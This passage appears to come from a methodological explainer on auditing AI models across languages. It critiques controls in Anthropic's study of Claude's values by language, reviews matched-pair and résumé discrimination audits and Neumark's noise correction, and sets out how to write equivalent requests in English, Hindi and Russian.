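To see how, imagine 1,000 conversations in each of two languages, with exactly the same opening requests. The model's first answer is warm 40% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B, so the true model effect is 20 points. In both languages, 80% of users who get a warm answer later say that they value personal connection, compared with 20% of those who get a cooler one. The analyst then separates the conversations by whether the user expressed that value:

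| Conversations | Warm first answers in A | Warm first answers in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 20 points |
| User later values connection | 320 of 440 (73%) | 480 of 560 (86%) | 13 points |
| User does not mention it | 80 of 560 (14%) | 120 of 440 (27%) | 13 points |

The adjusted estimate is 13 points because the control counts part of the model's effect as a difference between users. The unadjusted figure was correct.

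The same control can also show an effect where none exists. Suppose the model gives warm answers 50% of the time in both languages, but B's users are more reserved. After a warm answer, 80% of A's users mention connection and 40% of B's do. After a cooler answer, the figures are 20% and 10%.

| Conversations | Warm first answers in A | Warm first answers in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0 points |
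| User later values connection | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | 0 points |
| User does not mention it | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 750 (40%) | 20 points |

In language A, users who never mention connection have usually received a cool answer. In language B, many users don't mention it even after a warm answer, so the group that never mentions it contains more warm answers. The adjusted difference, averaged over B's mix of conversations, is 15 points in favor of B, even though the model treats both languages identically.

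Task and topic labels can have the same fault if they describe the whole conversation. An encouraging answer about a cover letter may lead the user to talk about their anxiety when a brisk one might not. If the conversation is then labeled "emotional support", the analyst will compare it with conversations that began as requests for support.

Dropping the control for users' later values would not be enough, because Anthropic also scored Claude's values over whole conversations. Claude's fifth answer responds to what the user has said in the previous four turns. If B's users are more reserved, Claude's later answers in B may be less warm for that reason, and without the control the estimate would include this difference. Keeping the control removes part of the first answer's effect. Taking the controls from the opening message alone and scoring only the first answer would avoid both problems.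 This would ignore how conversations develop, but it would give a much clearer estimate of how the model responds to a request.

How much this bias affects Anthropic's results depends on how many conversations have several turns and how often people express new values after the first answer. The true model effects could be larger or smaller than the published ones.

### The filter for subjective tasks

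Restricting the study to subjective tasks makes sense, since an assistant has little room to show warmth when converting miles to kilometers. In 2025 the filter kept 44.0% of conversations, and human reviewers found it 94% accurate. Such a filter will keep a different share of conversations in each language, because some groups of users ask for more advice and others for more facts. Filtering this way limits the results to subjective requests but doesn't by itself bias them.

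A more serious problem arises if the filter depends on Claude's answer. The 2025 version classified Claude's responses by whether they relied mainly on facts or required significant interpretation. Suppose 100 users in each language make the same request, asking which of two phones to buy. In language A, Claude gives 40 plain lists of specifications, 30 warm answers and 30 critical ones. In language B, it gives 10 lists, 30 warm answers and 60 critical ones. The filter drops the lists as factual. Warm answers then make up 30 of the remaining 60 in A (50%) and 30 of the remaining 90 in B (33%), although 30 users in each language got a warm answer. Controlling for task or topic cannot correct this, because the requests were already identical.

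Anthropic defines the 2026 sample by what the user asked for, which is safer, provided the filter judged the request without considering the answer.

### What the checks establish

Adjustment can't correct for a labeler that rates Hindi text as warmer than equivalent English text. Anthropic reviewed labels manually and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, according to The Decoder. If a conversation's labels stay the same after translation, the language itself is probably not affecting them. Anthropic does not rule out remaining bias, and at least 12 of the 20 languages were not included in this test. A translated conversation may also keep the original's conventions of politeness, so the test could miss errors that occur only with phrases native speakers use.

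This tested the labeler, not Claude's behavior, because the researchers translated existing conversations, including Claude's answers. To learn how Claude responds to the same request in another language, they would have had to translate only the request and collect a new answer.

The profiles of the three models give the method some further support. Sonnet 4.6 came out as warm and Opus 4.7 as cautious, which matches how users and Anthropic's staff describe them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the method measures something real. The Decoder points out that the company had already described its models in similar terms, so the match is not an independent check. The match also supports the comparison of models more than the comparison of languages, because a labeler that scored every Hindi conversation as slightly too warm would still rank the three models correctly.

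### Which conclusions depend on the adjustment

The study has strengths that a small experiment with invented prompts would lack. It covers hundreds of thousands of real requests, in languages that tests of AI models often neglect. Because it samples each model equally in every language, a preference for Opus among Russian users, for example, can't explain why Russian conversations look more rigorous. Anthropic is also open about not knowing what causes the differences or how much of the variation is desirable.

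Some of the comparison's conclusions hold up without perfect controls. The finding that certain values tend to appear together doesn't depend on why people choose a language, although the exact axes could change with different controls. In principle, Anthropic's statement that users of different languages already experience Claude differently doesn't depend on the adjustment either. The unadjusted averages would be the best evidence for that statement, because people experience the answers to their own requests, not to a standardized mix of requests. The adjusted profiles could show a larger or smaller gap than users encounter.

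The claim that Claude responds differently to the same kind of request across languages depends entirely on the adjustment, and so does the search for causes in the training data. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages may contain a larger share of professional writing. Both could plausibly explain a model effect, but not a difference that comes from users. Anthropic's separate evaluations find that Claude's knowledge and its handling of sensitive requests vary by language. This makes some model effect on values more likely, but doesn't show how large it is or which languages it favors.

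In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan in Hindi and Russian and come away with different impressions of its quality. That outcome also depends on the average difference between the languages holding for business plans. The language profiles average over every kind of subjective task in the sample, from fiction to advice about friends, so Claude could be warmer in Hindi on average and just as critical of business plans as it is in Russian. Sending one plan many times in both languages would settle that case without any need to adjust for who was asking.

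## Matched-pair audits in discrimination research

Sending an AI assistant the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian would be a *matched-pair audit*, or paired audit, because the two requests differ only in language. Social scientists developed the design to test employers and landlords for discrimination, because they faced the same problem as analysts of conversation logs. Employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, so two workers who look alike in the data may have looked quite different to the employer. An audit avoids this problem because the researcher decides what the employer sees.

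### From live testers to written applications

The major American audits of around 1990 used live testers. Researchers paired a white tester with a Black tester of similar height, age, dialect and dress, trained them for several days to interview in the same way, and sent them to apply for the same jobs. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, collected the results from three cities:

| City | Audits | Same outcome for both | Only the white tester got the job | Only the Black tester got the job |
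|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 85.8% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Washington | 241 | 75.1% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Denver | 145 | 86.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

Heckman wrote that "only a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in these figures, because the two testers usually had the same outcome. But in most of those cases neither tester got the job, and an employer who turns both away reveals little about which one they would choose. In Washington, at least one tester got the job in 100 audits. Both got it in 40 of these, only the white tester in 46, and only the Black tester in 14.

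A more serious problem is that no two testers are exactly alike. In Denver, one pair of testers accounted for ten of the twelve audits in which only the Black tester succeeded, and another pair accounted for five of the seven in which only the white tester did. These differences may reflect the testers' personalities more than the employers' attitudes. The testers also knew the purpose of the study. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) reports that training for one set of audits covered "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States", which could have affected how testers behaved in interviews.

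A *correspondence study* avoids both problems by using written applications instead of live testers. Researchers in Britain began using this method around 1970. The best-known American example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to over 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They chose names that were distinctively white or Black in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognize as such.

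Most ads received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a Black-sounding name randomly assigned to one résumé of each kind. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white-sounding name raised it by about as much as eight extra years of experience.

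Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with a day or two between pairs to avoid making employers suspicious. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of employer contact within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% for white names.

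Kline and colleagues sent up to 1,000 applications to each company, so they could also compare companies. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include at most about one company. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but the gender gap varied even more between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some companies favored men and others favored women.

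Gaps in opposite directions could also cancel out in an audit of languages, so a tester needs enough pairs of each kind of request, not just a large total.

### What a paired comparison estimates

The estimate from an audit is the average difference within pairs. For two testers who apply for the same job, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0:

Estimated gap = average over pairs of [white tester's outcome − Black tester's outcome]

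Pairs in which both testers had the same outcome contribute zero, so the estimate is the difference between the number of pairs in which only the white tester succeeded and the number in which only the Black tester did, divided by the total number of pairs. For Washington, this gives (46 − 14) / 241, or 13.3 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The same calculation, applied to pairs of requests in two languages, estimates the model effect.

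Pairing makes the estimate more precise because both testers apply to the same employer, so differences between employers largely cancel out. If the testers in Washington had applied to different employers, the researchers would have needed about 1.7 times as many audits to get the same margin of error. That margin somewhat understates the uncertainty because it is calculated as if the audits were independent, even though only five pairs of testers carried them out.

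Correspondence studies add random assignment. Nobody can assign a race to a live tester, so if one tester is more charming, the same group always gets that advantage. A researcher can assign names to résumés at random, and with enough applications the résumés under both sets of names will be about equally good, even in qualities the researcher never thought to measure. Any gap in employers' responses too large to be chance must then come from the names.

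Randomization doesn't make the jobs or résumés representative. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper ads, so they could not study jobs that people find through friends. Heckman also objects that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, while discrimination in the market depends on the firms where people find work. If Black workers can avoid the worst employers, an audit that includes those employers will overstate the discrimination they experience. A language audit has a similar limitation, since it may include requests that people have stopped sending in Hindi after getting poor answers.

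Randomization also doesn't show what an employer infers from a name. An audit can find a gap between two groups even if employers think equally well of both on average and hold them to the same standard.

### How noise can look like discrimination

Heckman and the economist Peter Siegelman raised this last problem in 1993. Their argument starts from the fact that a callback is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an employer calls applicants whose apparent quality is above some threshold, c. Apparent quality is the sum of q, the quality of the résumé, and u, a noise term for everything else that affects the employer's judgment. An applicant gets a callback when

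q + u > c

If u follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then

Probability of a callback = Φ((q − c) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

An audit gives both groups the same q. Suppose employers also apply the same threshold to both groups, and the average of u is zero for each. The only difference is that σ is 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B, perhaps because employers disagree more about what to expect from B's applicants. Heckman used the same amounts of noise in his own example. The callback rates are then:

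| Quality of the résumés | Group A (σ = 1) | Group B (σ = 1.5) | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the threshold | 15.9% | 25.2% | Employers favor B |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | No gap |
| One unit above the threshold | 84.1% | 74.8% | Employers favor A |

Unusually favorable and unusually unfavorable values of u are both more common in group B. This helps group B applicants with weak résumés, who need an unusually favorable u to get a callback, and hurts those with strong résumés, who miss out only if u is unusually unfavorable. Two careful research teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same employers if one sent weaker résumés than the other.

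Sending more applications would not help, because the gap at each level of quality is real and a larger sample would only measure it more precisely. Researchers also can't easily tell in which direction the result is biased. They would need to know how their résumés compare with those that employers normally receive, and Neumark points out that they can rarely find this out.

The threshold causes the problem. If the outcome were a wage offer that rose steadily with apparent quality, the noise would average out and the two groups would receive the same average offer.

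### Neumark's remedy

Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different quality within the same study. If all the résumés were of the same quality, a gap between groups could come from different thresholds, different noise, or both. Using two levels of quality also lets researchers measure how much a better résumé helps each group, and it helps less when there is more noise.

Suppose a researcher sends weaker résumés, one unit below A's threshold, and stronger ones, one unit above it:

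| Group | Weaker résumés | Stronger résumés |
|---|---|---|
| A, noise of 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| B, noise of 1.5, same threshold as A | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| B, noise of 1.5, threshold half a unit higher than A's | 15.9% | 63.1% |

In the last row, employers hold B to a higher standard, but an audit that used only the weaker résumés would find no gap. To detect the discrimination, the researcher converts each callback rate into its position on a standard bell curve. A's positions are −1 for the weaker résumés and +1 for the stronger ones, a rise of 2. B's are −1 and +0.33, a rise of 1.33. Dividing 2 by 1.33 gives 1.5, which is B's noise relative to A's. Multiplying B's positions by 1.5 puts them on A's scale, at −1.5 and +0.5. Both are half a unit lower than A's, which is the difference in thresholds.

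This works only if employers give both groups the same credit for a better résumé. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. Greater noise could explain the smaller increase, or employers may give Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which would itself be discrimination. Neumark suggests a partial test that uses several qualifications. If noise is the only cause, it should weaken the effect of every qualification in the same proportion.

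Neumark found stronger evidence of discrimination when he applied the method to these data. The original gap was about 3 points, but after separating out the noise, he estimated an effect of 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the sample and the control variables. Noise was 15–37% higher for Black-sounding names. Because the résumés were apparently weak relative to employers' thresholds, this extra noise had partly hidden the discrimination.

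These estimates are much less certain than the original gap. The difference in noise was not statistically significant, and only one of the four main estimates of discrimination was significant at the 5% level. All four became significant when Neumark kept only the qualifications that best fit his assumption, but he chose those qualifications using the same data.

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten studies that had varied the applicants' qualifications. The evidence of discrimination held up in all four housing studies. In the six labor-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the labor-market results, in percentage points, were:

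| Country and minority group | Disadvantage before correction | Disadvantage after correction | Group's noise relative to the majority's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Middle Eastern | 9.5 | 10.2 | 1.03 |
| Canada, Chinese | 5.3 | 13.1 | 1.46 |
| Canada, Pakistani | 7.3 | 7.6 (not significant) | 0.97 |
| Belgium, Turkish | 8.2 | −4.4 (not significant) | 0.49 |
| Malaysia, Malay (compared with Chinese) | 15.2 | −24.4 | 0.11 |

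Losing significance doesn't always mean that discrimination has disappeared. For Pakistani applicants in Canada, the estimate hardly changed but became much less precise. The Malaysian result is also doubtful. It implies that employers' judgments of Malay applicants varied only about a ninth as much as their judgments of Chinese applicants, and it seems more likely that the method's assumptions failed there. The re-analysis shows that the problem can matter a great deal, but the correction is too imprecise to settle every case.

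Neumark doesn't count the effect of noise as discrimination, because that effect depends on how strong the researcher chose to make the résumés. Neumark and Rich explain that the bias would disappear if the invented applicants had the same range of qualifications as real ones.

### What else a name conveys

A name can suggest social class as well as race. Kline and colleagues cite several studies, including one by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, showing that parents' income and education differ from name to name among both distinctively Black and distinctively white names. An employer who prefers Emily to Lakisha may therefore be reacting partly to the family background that each name suggests. Avoiding this problem requires what the political scientists Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey call *information equivalence*, meaning that changing one feature, such as race, does not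 change what the reader believes about other background features, such as class.

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers were responding to the social class a name suggests by using birth records to find the average education of mothers who chose each name. That average had little relationship to the callback rate. Kline and colleagues found no clear differences in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on a few unusual names. But if employers assume that all Black applicants come from poorer families, every Black-sounding name would reduce callbacks by the same amount, and neither check would detect it.

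How much the cause of a gap matters depends on the purpose of the study. US law forbids employers to act on assumptions about racial groups, so a racial gap is evidence of illegal treatment whether it comes from dislike or from guesses about class. An economist who wants to know why employers discriminate needs to separate these causes. Similarly, a developer who wants to fix a gap between languages needs to know what causes it.

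*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of how much the choice of signal matters for language models. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for medical, legal or salary advice where the right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss.

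Tonneau and colleagues signaled that a user was Black in four ways: a first name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation with a Black user, or a version of the request in African American English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results, one favoring Black users and another favoring white users, so the signals were not interchangeable. They used the direction most signals agreed on as a reference. A study with only one signal would have disagreed with it 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but these figures show that the choice of signal can easily change a conclusion.

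They also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often two of the models identified the user as Black when the signal was meant to suggest it:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

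A model may answer differently when the user's name changes, even if it would not identify the user's race when asked. The results for OLMo 2 suggest something similar for dialect, although a model's stated guess is only a rough guide to what affects its answers. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet it showed larger differences between that dialect and standard English than any other model, so the wording itself may have changed the answers.

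Of the four signals, dialect is the most similar to language because it changes the wording of the whole request instead of adding a fact about the user. Its results also agreed least with those of the other signals. In an audit of languages, a gap between Hindi and English could also come from the form of the text and not from the model's associations with Hindi speakers. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting each result and the range instead of a single average.

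Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with six signals and seven models. Average responses were strongly correlated across signals because the question largely determines the answer, whoever is asking. The differences between groups are small by comparison, so changing the signal can alter or reverse them while leaving most answers the same. Explicit statements of identity produced larger differences than subtler signals, although real users rarely make such statements.

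### When the audited party is a model

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the résumé audit directly to fourteen language models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to call back one candidate for a real job posting. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for a distinctively white or Black name. Some of the results were:

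| Model and release date | Overall callback rate | Pairs where only the white name succeeded | Pairs where only the Black name succeeded | Gap in favor of white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points |
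| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 points |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favored white names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black names, although two of those results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many models. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias, but they did not test this, and they had only one model from 2023.

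The threshold problem also affects this comparison because some models were much stricter than others. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so most were far above its threshold. If its assessments of candidates with Black names were 10% more variable, that alone would produce a gap of about 2 percentage points in favor of white names, even if its average assessments of both groups were the same. In a model as strict as GPT-oss-120b, the same difference in variability would favor Black names by about 2 percentage points.

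Noise probably can't explain all the results. GLM-5.1 accepted most candidates and still favored Black names, the opposite of what greater noise for Black names would produce. But noise makes the contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later models harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues did not use Neumark's correction, though they could probably have tried it because their candidates differed in education and work history.

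In other ways, a model is easier to audit than an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so researchers have to send different résumés and rely on chance to balance them. With a model, researchers can submit the same résumé under both names in separate conversations. If the model has no memory of the first conversation, it can't detect the duplicate or compare the candidates, and its decision on one can't affect its decision on the other. Researchers can also repeat each request, whereas an employer normally makes each decision once. The audit also doesn't need live testers, whose expectations could affect the result.

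None of this removes the threshold, because refusals and labels such as "warm" or "not warm" are still yes-or-no outcomes. A tester can reduce the problem for warmth by scoring answers on a scale, much as hiring studies avoid it by using wage offers. Refusals are harder to put on a scale because a model usually either helps with a risky request or doesn't.

Suppose a model refuses a request when its judgment of the danger exceeds a threshold. Its judgments are equally high on average in languages A and B but noisier in B, with the same noise of 1 and 1.5 as before. It refuses a mild request, one unit below the threshold, 15.9% of the time in A and 25.2% in B. It refuses a dangerous request, one unit above the threshold, 84.1% of the time in A and 74.8% in B. A tester who sent only mild requests would conclude that the model is too cautious in B, and one who sent only dangerous requests would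 conclude that it is too permissive there.

Both testers would have measured a real model effect for the requests they sent. In hiring, Neumark can treat the effect of noise as a product of the study's design, but noisier behavior in one language is a property of the model that users experience. People who write in B get more refusals of harmless requests and more help with harmful ones. A gap at one level of severity can't be assumed to hold at another. If nine in ten requests in B are mild and the rest are dangerous, the model's refusal rate is about 7.5 percentage points higher than it would be for the same requests in A. If half are mild and half are dangerous, the overall gap is zero.

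Repeating one request thousands of times can't show whether the gap comes from noise or from a different threshold. It would give the tester a precise refusal rate of 25.2% in B, but a lower threshold with less noise could produce the same rate. The tester has to vary the severity of the requests, as in Neumark's method. If the model refuses more often in B for both mild and dangerous requests, it is probably stricter in B. If it refuses more mild requests but fewer dangerous ones, its judgments are probably noisier. The developer would need to make the model less strict in B in the first case and more consistent in the second.

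Neumark's assumption that a sign of danger counts equally in both languages also needs checking. If the model often misses veiled threats in Hindi, making a request more threatening will raise the refusal rate less in Hindi than in English, and poor comprehension will appear as noise in the method's estimates. A tester can vary several signs of danger separately, such as a stated intention to hurt someone and a request for exact quantities of a poison. If one has much less effect in Hindi but the other has the same effect in both languages, noise is not the whole explanation.

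## Writing the same request in two languages

A paired audit of languages needs *equivalent requests*, which give the model the same task, facts and social signals in each language, as far as the languages allow. A careful word-for-word translation can easily fail to do this. If the Hindi version of a request sounds like a letter to a government office and the English version sounds like a message to a friend, the tester may mistake an effect of formality for an effect of language.

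### Three levels of equivalence

Two versions of a request can match at three levels:

- literal content, meaning the words and the order of the ideas
- task and facts, meaning what the user wants done, the information they give and how hard the task is
- social signals, meaning politeness, formality, fluency and anything else that suggests who is writing

Keeping a task the same in two languages often requires changing the literal wording. For *MultiNRC* (2025), a set of reasoning problems, annotators wrote problems in their own languages and then translated some into English, preserving the logic rather than the words. They left out riddles and wordplay, which they could not translate reliably. In the six-language test of Claude, Baluta also put meaning ahead of literal wording and wanted each prompt to sound like a native speaker's question. Baluta's standard of keeping the number of content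 words about equal can conflict with these aims, because one language may need a phrase where another has a single word.

A literal translation can also change how polite a request sounds. English speakers often soften a request by phrasing it as a question, such as "Could you please take a look?" In Russian, a plain imperative with *pozhaluysta* ("please") is ordinarily polite, and a literal translation of the English question can sound stiff. Hindi has a word for "please", *kripya*, but it is more typical of public notices, and speakers usually show politeness through the verb ending.

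Writing in Hindi also requires choices that English doesn't. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025), a study of honorifics, describes how Hindi and Bengali grammar marks respect for the person addressed and for people mentioned. A Hindi speaker who writes "my sister will cook" must choose a respectful or a familiar verb form.

These signals can affect the answers. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models to polite, rude and blunt prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, and scored them on qualities such as clarity and depth. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. An audit might therefore rate the models higher in Hindi if all its prompts were deferential than if they were assertive.

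A prompt's fluency can also signal who wrote it. *Lost in Translation*, a 2026 study of non-native English (unrelated to the chart-reading study of the same name), used a model to rewrite English prompts at set levels of fluency. People who checked 100 of the rewrites rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, so a tester can vary fluency while mostly keeping the task the same. An awkward Hindi translation could reduce fluency by accident and make the writer seem like a foreigner.

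Facts and social signals can also conflict, which is the problem of information equivalence from résumé audits. A price in dollars in a Hindi request would suggest that the writer lives abroad, but changing the currency changes a fact. For a study of warmth, it makes sense to give up literal content first, but whether to preserve facts or signals depends on the effect the study is meant to estimate.

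### Why translating only from English biases the comparison

Even an error-free translation usually differs from text originally written in the language. Linguists call this style *translationese*. It comes partly from the grammar of the source language and partly from translators' habits, such as simplifying sentences or spelling out what the original left implicit. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that frequent use of *auch* ("also") was one of the strongest signs that a German text was not a translation, while *äußerst* ("extremely") suggested that it was.

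One study's software could tell translated from original German 99.8% of the time in speeches from the European Parliament, but it worked on passages of about 2,000 tokens, and short prompts would be much harder to classify. The software labeled 60.2% of the German passages that Gemini had generated as translations, while a native speaker who judged a small sample of Gemini's sentences labeled none of them as translations. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the native speaker saw isolated sentences, but it suggests that a native speaker's approval doesn't rule out translationese.

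If every request in an audit is first written in English, only the versions in other languages contain translationese. Suppose that a translated prompt lowers the warmth score of the answer by 0.4 points in any language, and that language itself has no effect. An audit with English originals will then show the model as 0.4 points less warm in Hindi than in English, and an audit with Hindi originals will show the reverse. If half the requests originate in each language, the two errors cancel out, provided that translation lowers the score equally in both directions.

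*CulturALL* (2026), a test of tasks that depend on local culture, shows that accuracy can be lower in English when the prompts are translated from other languages. Accuracy was 36.4% on the English translations, about 8 points lower than on the originals. The researchers suggest that translation lost some of the cultural context. The gap could be smaller for requests that depend less on local knowledge.

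It is less clear how much translationese alone changes a model's answers. In *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025), a model edited translated prompts in 12 languages to make them more natural. The edited prompts differed from the translations by 24% on a measure of changed characters, and the answers differed by 64%. But the researchers generated only one answer per prompt, and a model can write two quite different long answers to the same prompt. Some edits may also have changed the task. In one of the paper's illustrations of the method, replacing "Thanksgiving" in a German prompt with *Erntedankfest*, which is a more natural word in German but a different festival, changes the suggested dishes from American to German.

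Starting in English also limits what the requests are about. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) used 29 models to compare translations of a well-known English knowledge test with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The translated and local tests ranked the models similarly when they covered similar school subjects (rank correlation up to 0.89), but less so when the local test covered facts about Sweden (0.51). The Sweden test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of the difference. Translated English requests are therefore reasonable for studying tasks that people everywhere bring to an assistant, but poor for studying local ones.

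Filtering out bad translations doesn't solve either problem. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of eight models' advice about relationships with other people, repeated its analysis with only the prompts whose translations were closest in meaning to the originals. Of 60 differences between languages, 59 kept the same direction. This is good evidence that mistranslations did not cause the results, but the remaining prompts were still translations.

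### Choosing the request and fixing its facts

The first step is to draw requests from every language in the study, so that no single language supplies all the originals. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) took the plot summary of one novel from each of 14 languages and produced every summary in all 14. They found no significant effect of translation on the morals people drew from the summaries, although a language model might be more sensitive to wording than a human reader.

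An audit of English, Hindi and Russian might use 60 requests, with 20 first written in each language. The tester should report the gap in the model's behavior between languages separately for each source language. If the model seems less warm in Hindi only for requests first written in English, translation is a likely cause, though the requests from each source language also differ in content. Translators should work directly between Hindi and Russian where possible, because going through English could add English habits to the translations.

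Suppose that one of the Hindi requests asks for feedback on a plan to sell *tiffin*, the usual Indian word for a packed lunch. The tester removes anything that could identify the writer and lists the facts that every version must contain. The English version might be:

> I plan to sell home-cooked lunches to offices nearby. My older sister will do the cooking. We should sell about 40 lunches a day, 22 days a month, at $15 each. Ingredients and packaging cost $9 per lunch, and the kitchen and delivery cost $3,000 a month. We already have the permits we need. Could you tell me what you think?

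The tester next decides how to handle money, places, law and names, and applies the same rules to all 60 requests. Converting $15 at the exchange rate would give a lunch costing well over 1,000 rupees, which would make the Hindi plan look absurd. Keeping dollars would make the Hindi writer look foreign. A better rule is to choose a believable local price and multiply every other amount by the same factor:

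| | English | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a lunch | $15 | 150 rupees | 450 rubles |
| Ingredients and packaging per lunch | $9 | 90 rupees | 270 rubles |
| Kitchen and delivery per month | $3,000 | 30,000 rupees | 90,000 rubles |
| Lunches a day needed to cover costs | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Profit per month at 40 lunches a day | $2,280 | 22,800 rupees | 68,400 rubles |

The plan's arithmetic is now equally sound in each language, but the profit may be a decent income in one country and a poor one in another. A more encouraging answer in one language could therefore be justified. The tester could avoid this by giving all costs as percentages of sales, but few people would describe their sister's cooking business that way.

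The model can also infer from local currency where the user probably lives. To separate the effect of language from that of country, the tester can add an English version with prices in rupees. Many people in India could write either that version or the Hindi one, so comparing the two shows what an Indian user would gain or lose by switching languages. Comparing the Hindi version with the English one in dollars instead shows how the model treats a typical user of each language.

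The sentence about permits keeps differences in food law from affecting the answer. This request needs no names or towns. If a request does need a name, the tester should use several names that are common in each language and that suggest a similar social background.

The opening words also need care because Hindi verbs, like Russian past-tense verbs, can reveal the writer's gender. "I want to" is usually *chahta hoon* for a man and *chahti hoon* for a woman. "My plan is to" avoids the problem and sounds natural in all three languages.

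### Two translators and a third to reconcile them

Survey researchers' standard method for asking the same question in many languages is TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) describes the European Social Survey's procedure. At least two translators work into their native language, preferably each translating the whole questionnaire. They then meet a reviewer to compare versions, and an adjudicator settles any remaining disagreement. One person can be both reviewer and adjudicator, so the smallest team has three people.

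Dorer argues that a translator who works alone cannot discuss alternatives and may not notice regional differences or personal habits. Discussion also helps because surveys often need words people say rather than write, and so do requests to a chatbot.

In the lunch example, the Hindi original ends with *dekhkar bataiye, kaisa laga*, roughly "have a look and tell me how you found it". One Russian translator might write *otsenite moy plan* ("evaluate my plan") and another *posmotrite, pozhaluysta, i skazhite, chto dumayete* ("please have a look and say what you think"). Both are correct Russian, but the first is a request for a verdict and might well get a stricter answer. The reviewer should choose the second and note the reason. *Documenting Survey Translation* (2020) gives advice on keeping such records. Readers of an audit can also use them to judge the translation choices.

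The team should pretest the requests by having some native speakers read them. It should not pretest the requests on the model under study, because seeing the model's answers could influence which wording the team chooses.

Many requests will share phrases such as "tell me what you think". *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which put survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, translated each repeated phrase once per language and reused that translation. This keeps the prompts consistent, but one stiff translation would affect every prompt that contains it. For open-ended requests, using several natural endings is safer.

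### Back-translation and its limits

*Back-translation* is an older check. Behr and Hanke (2019) list the steps: translate the text, have someone translate the result back into the original language, compare it with the original, and correct any errors. It lets a researcher who can't read Hindi look for mistakes in a Hindi text.

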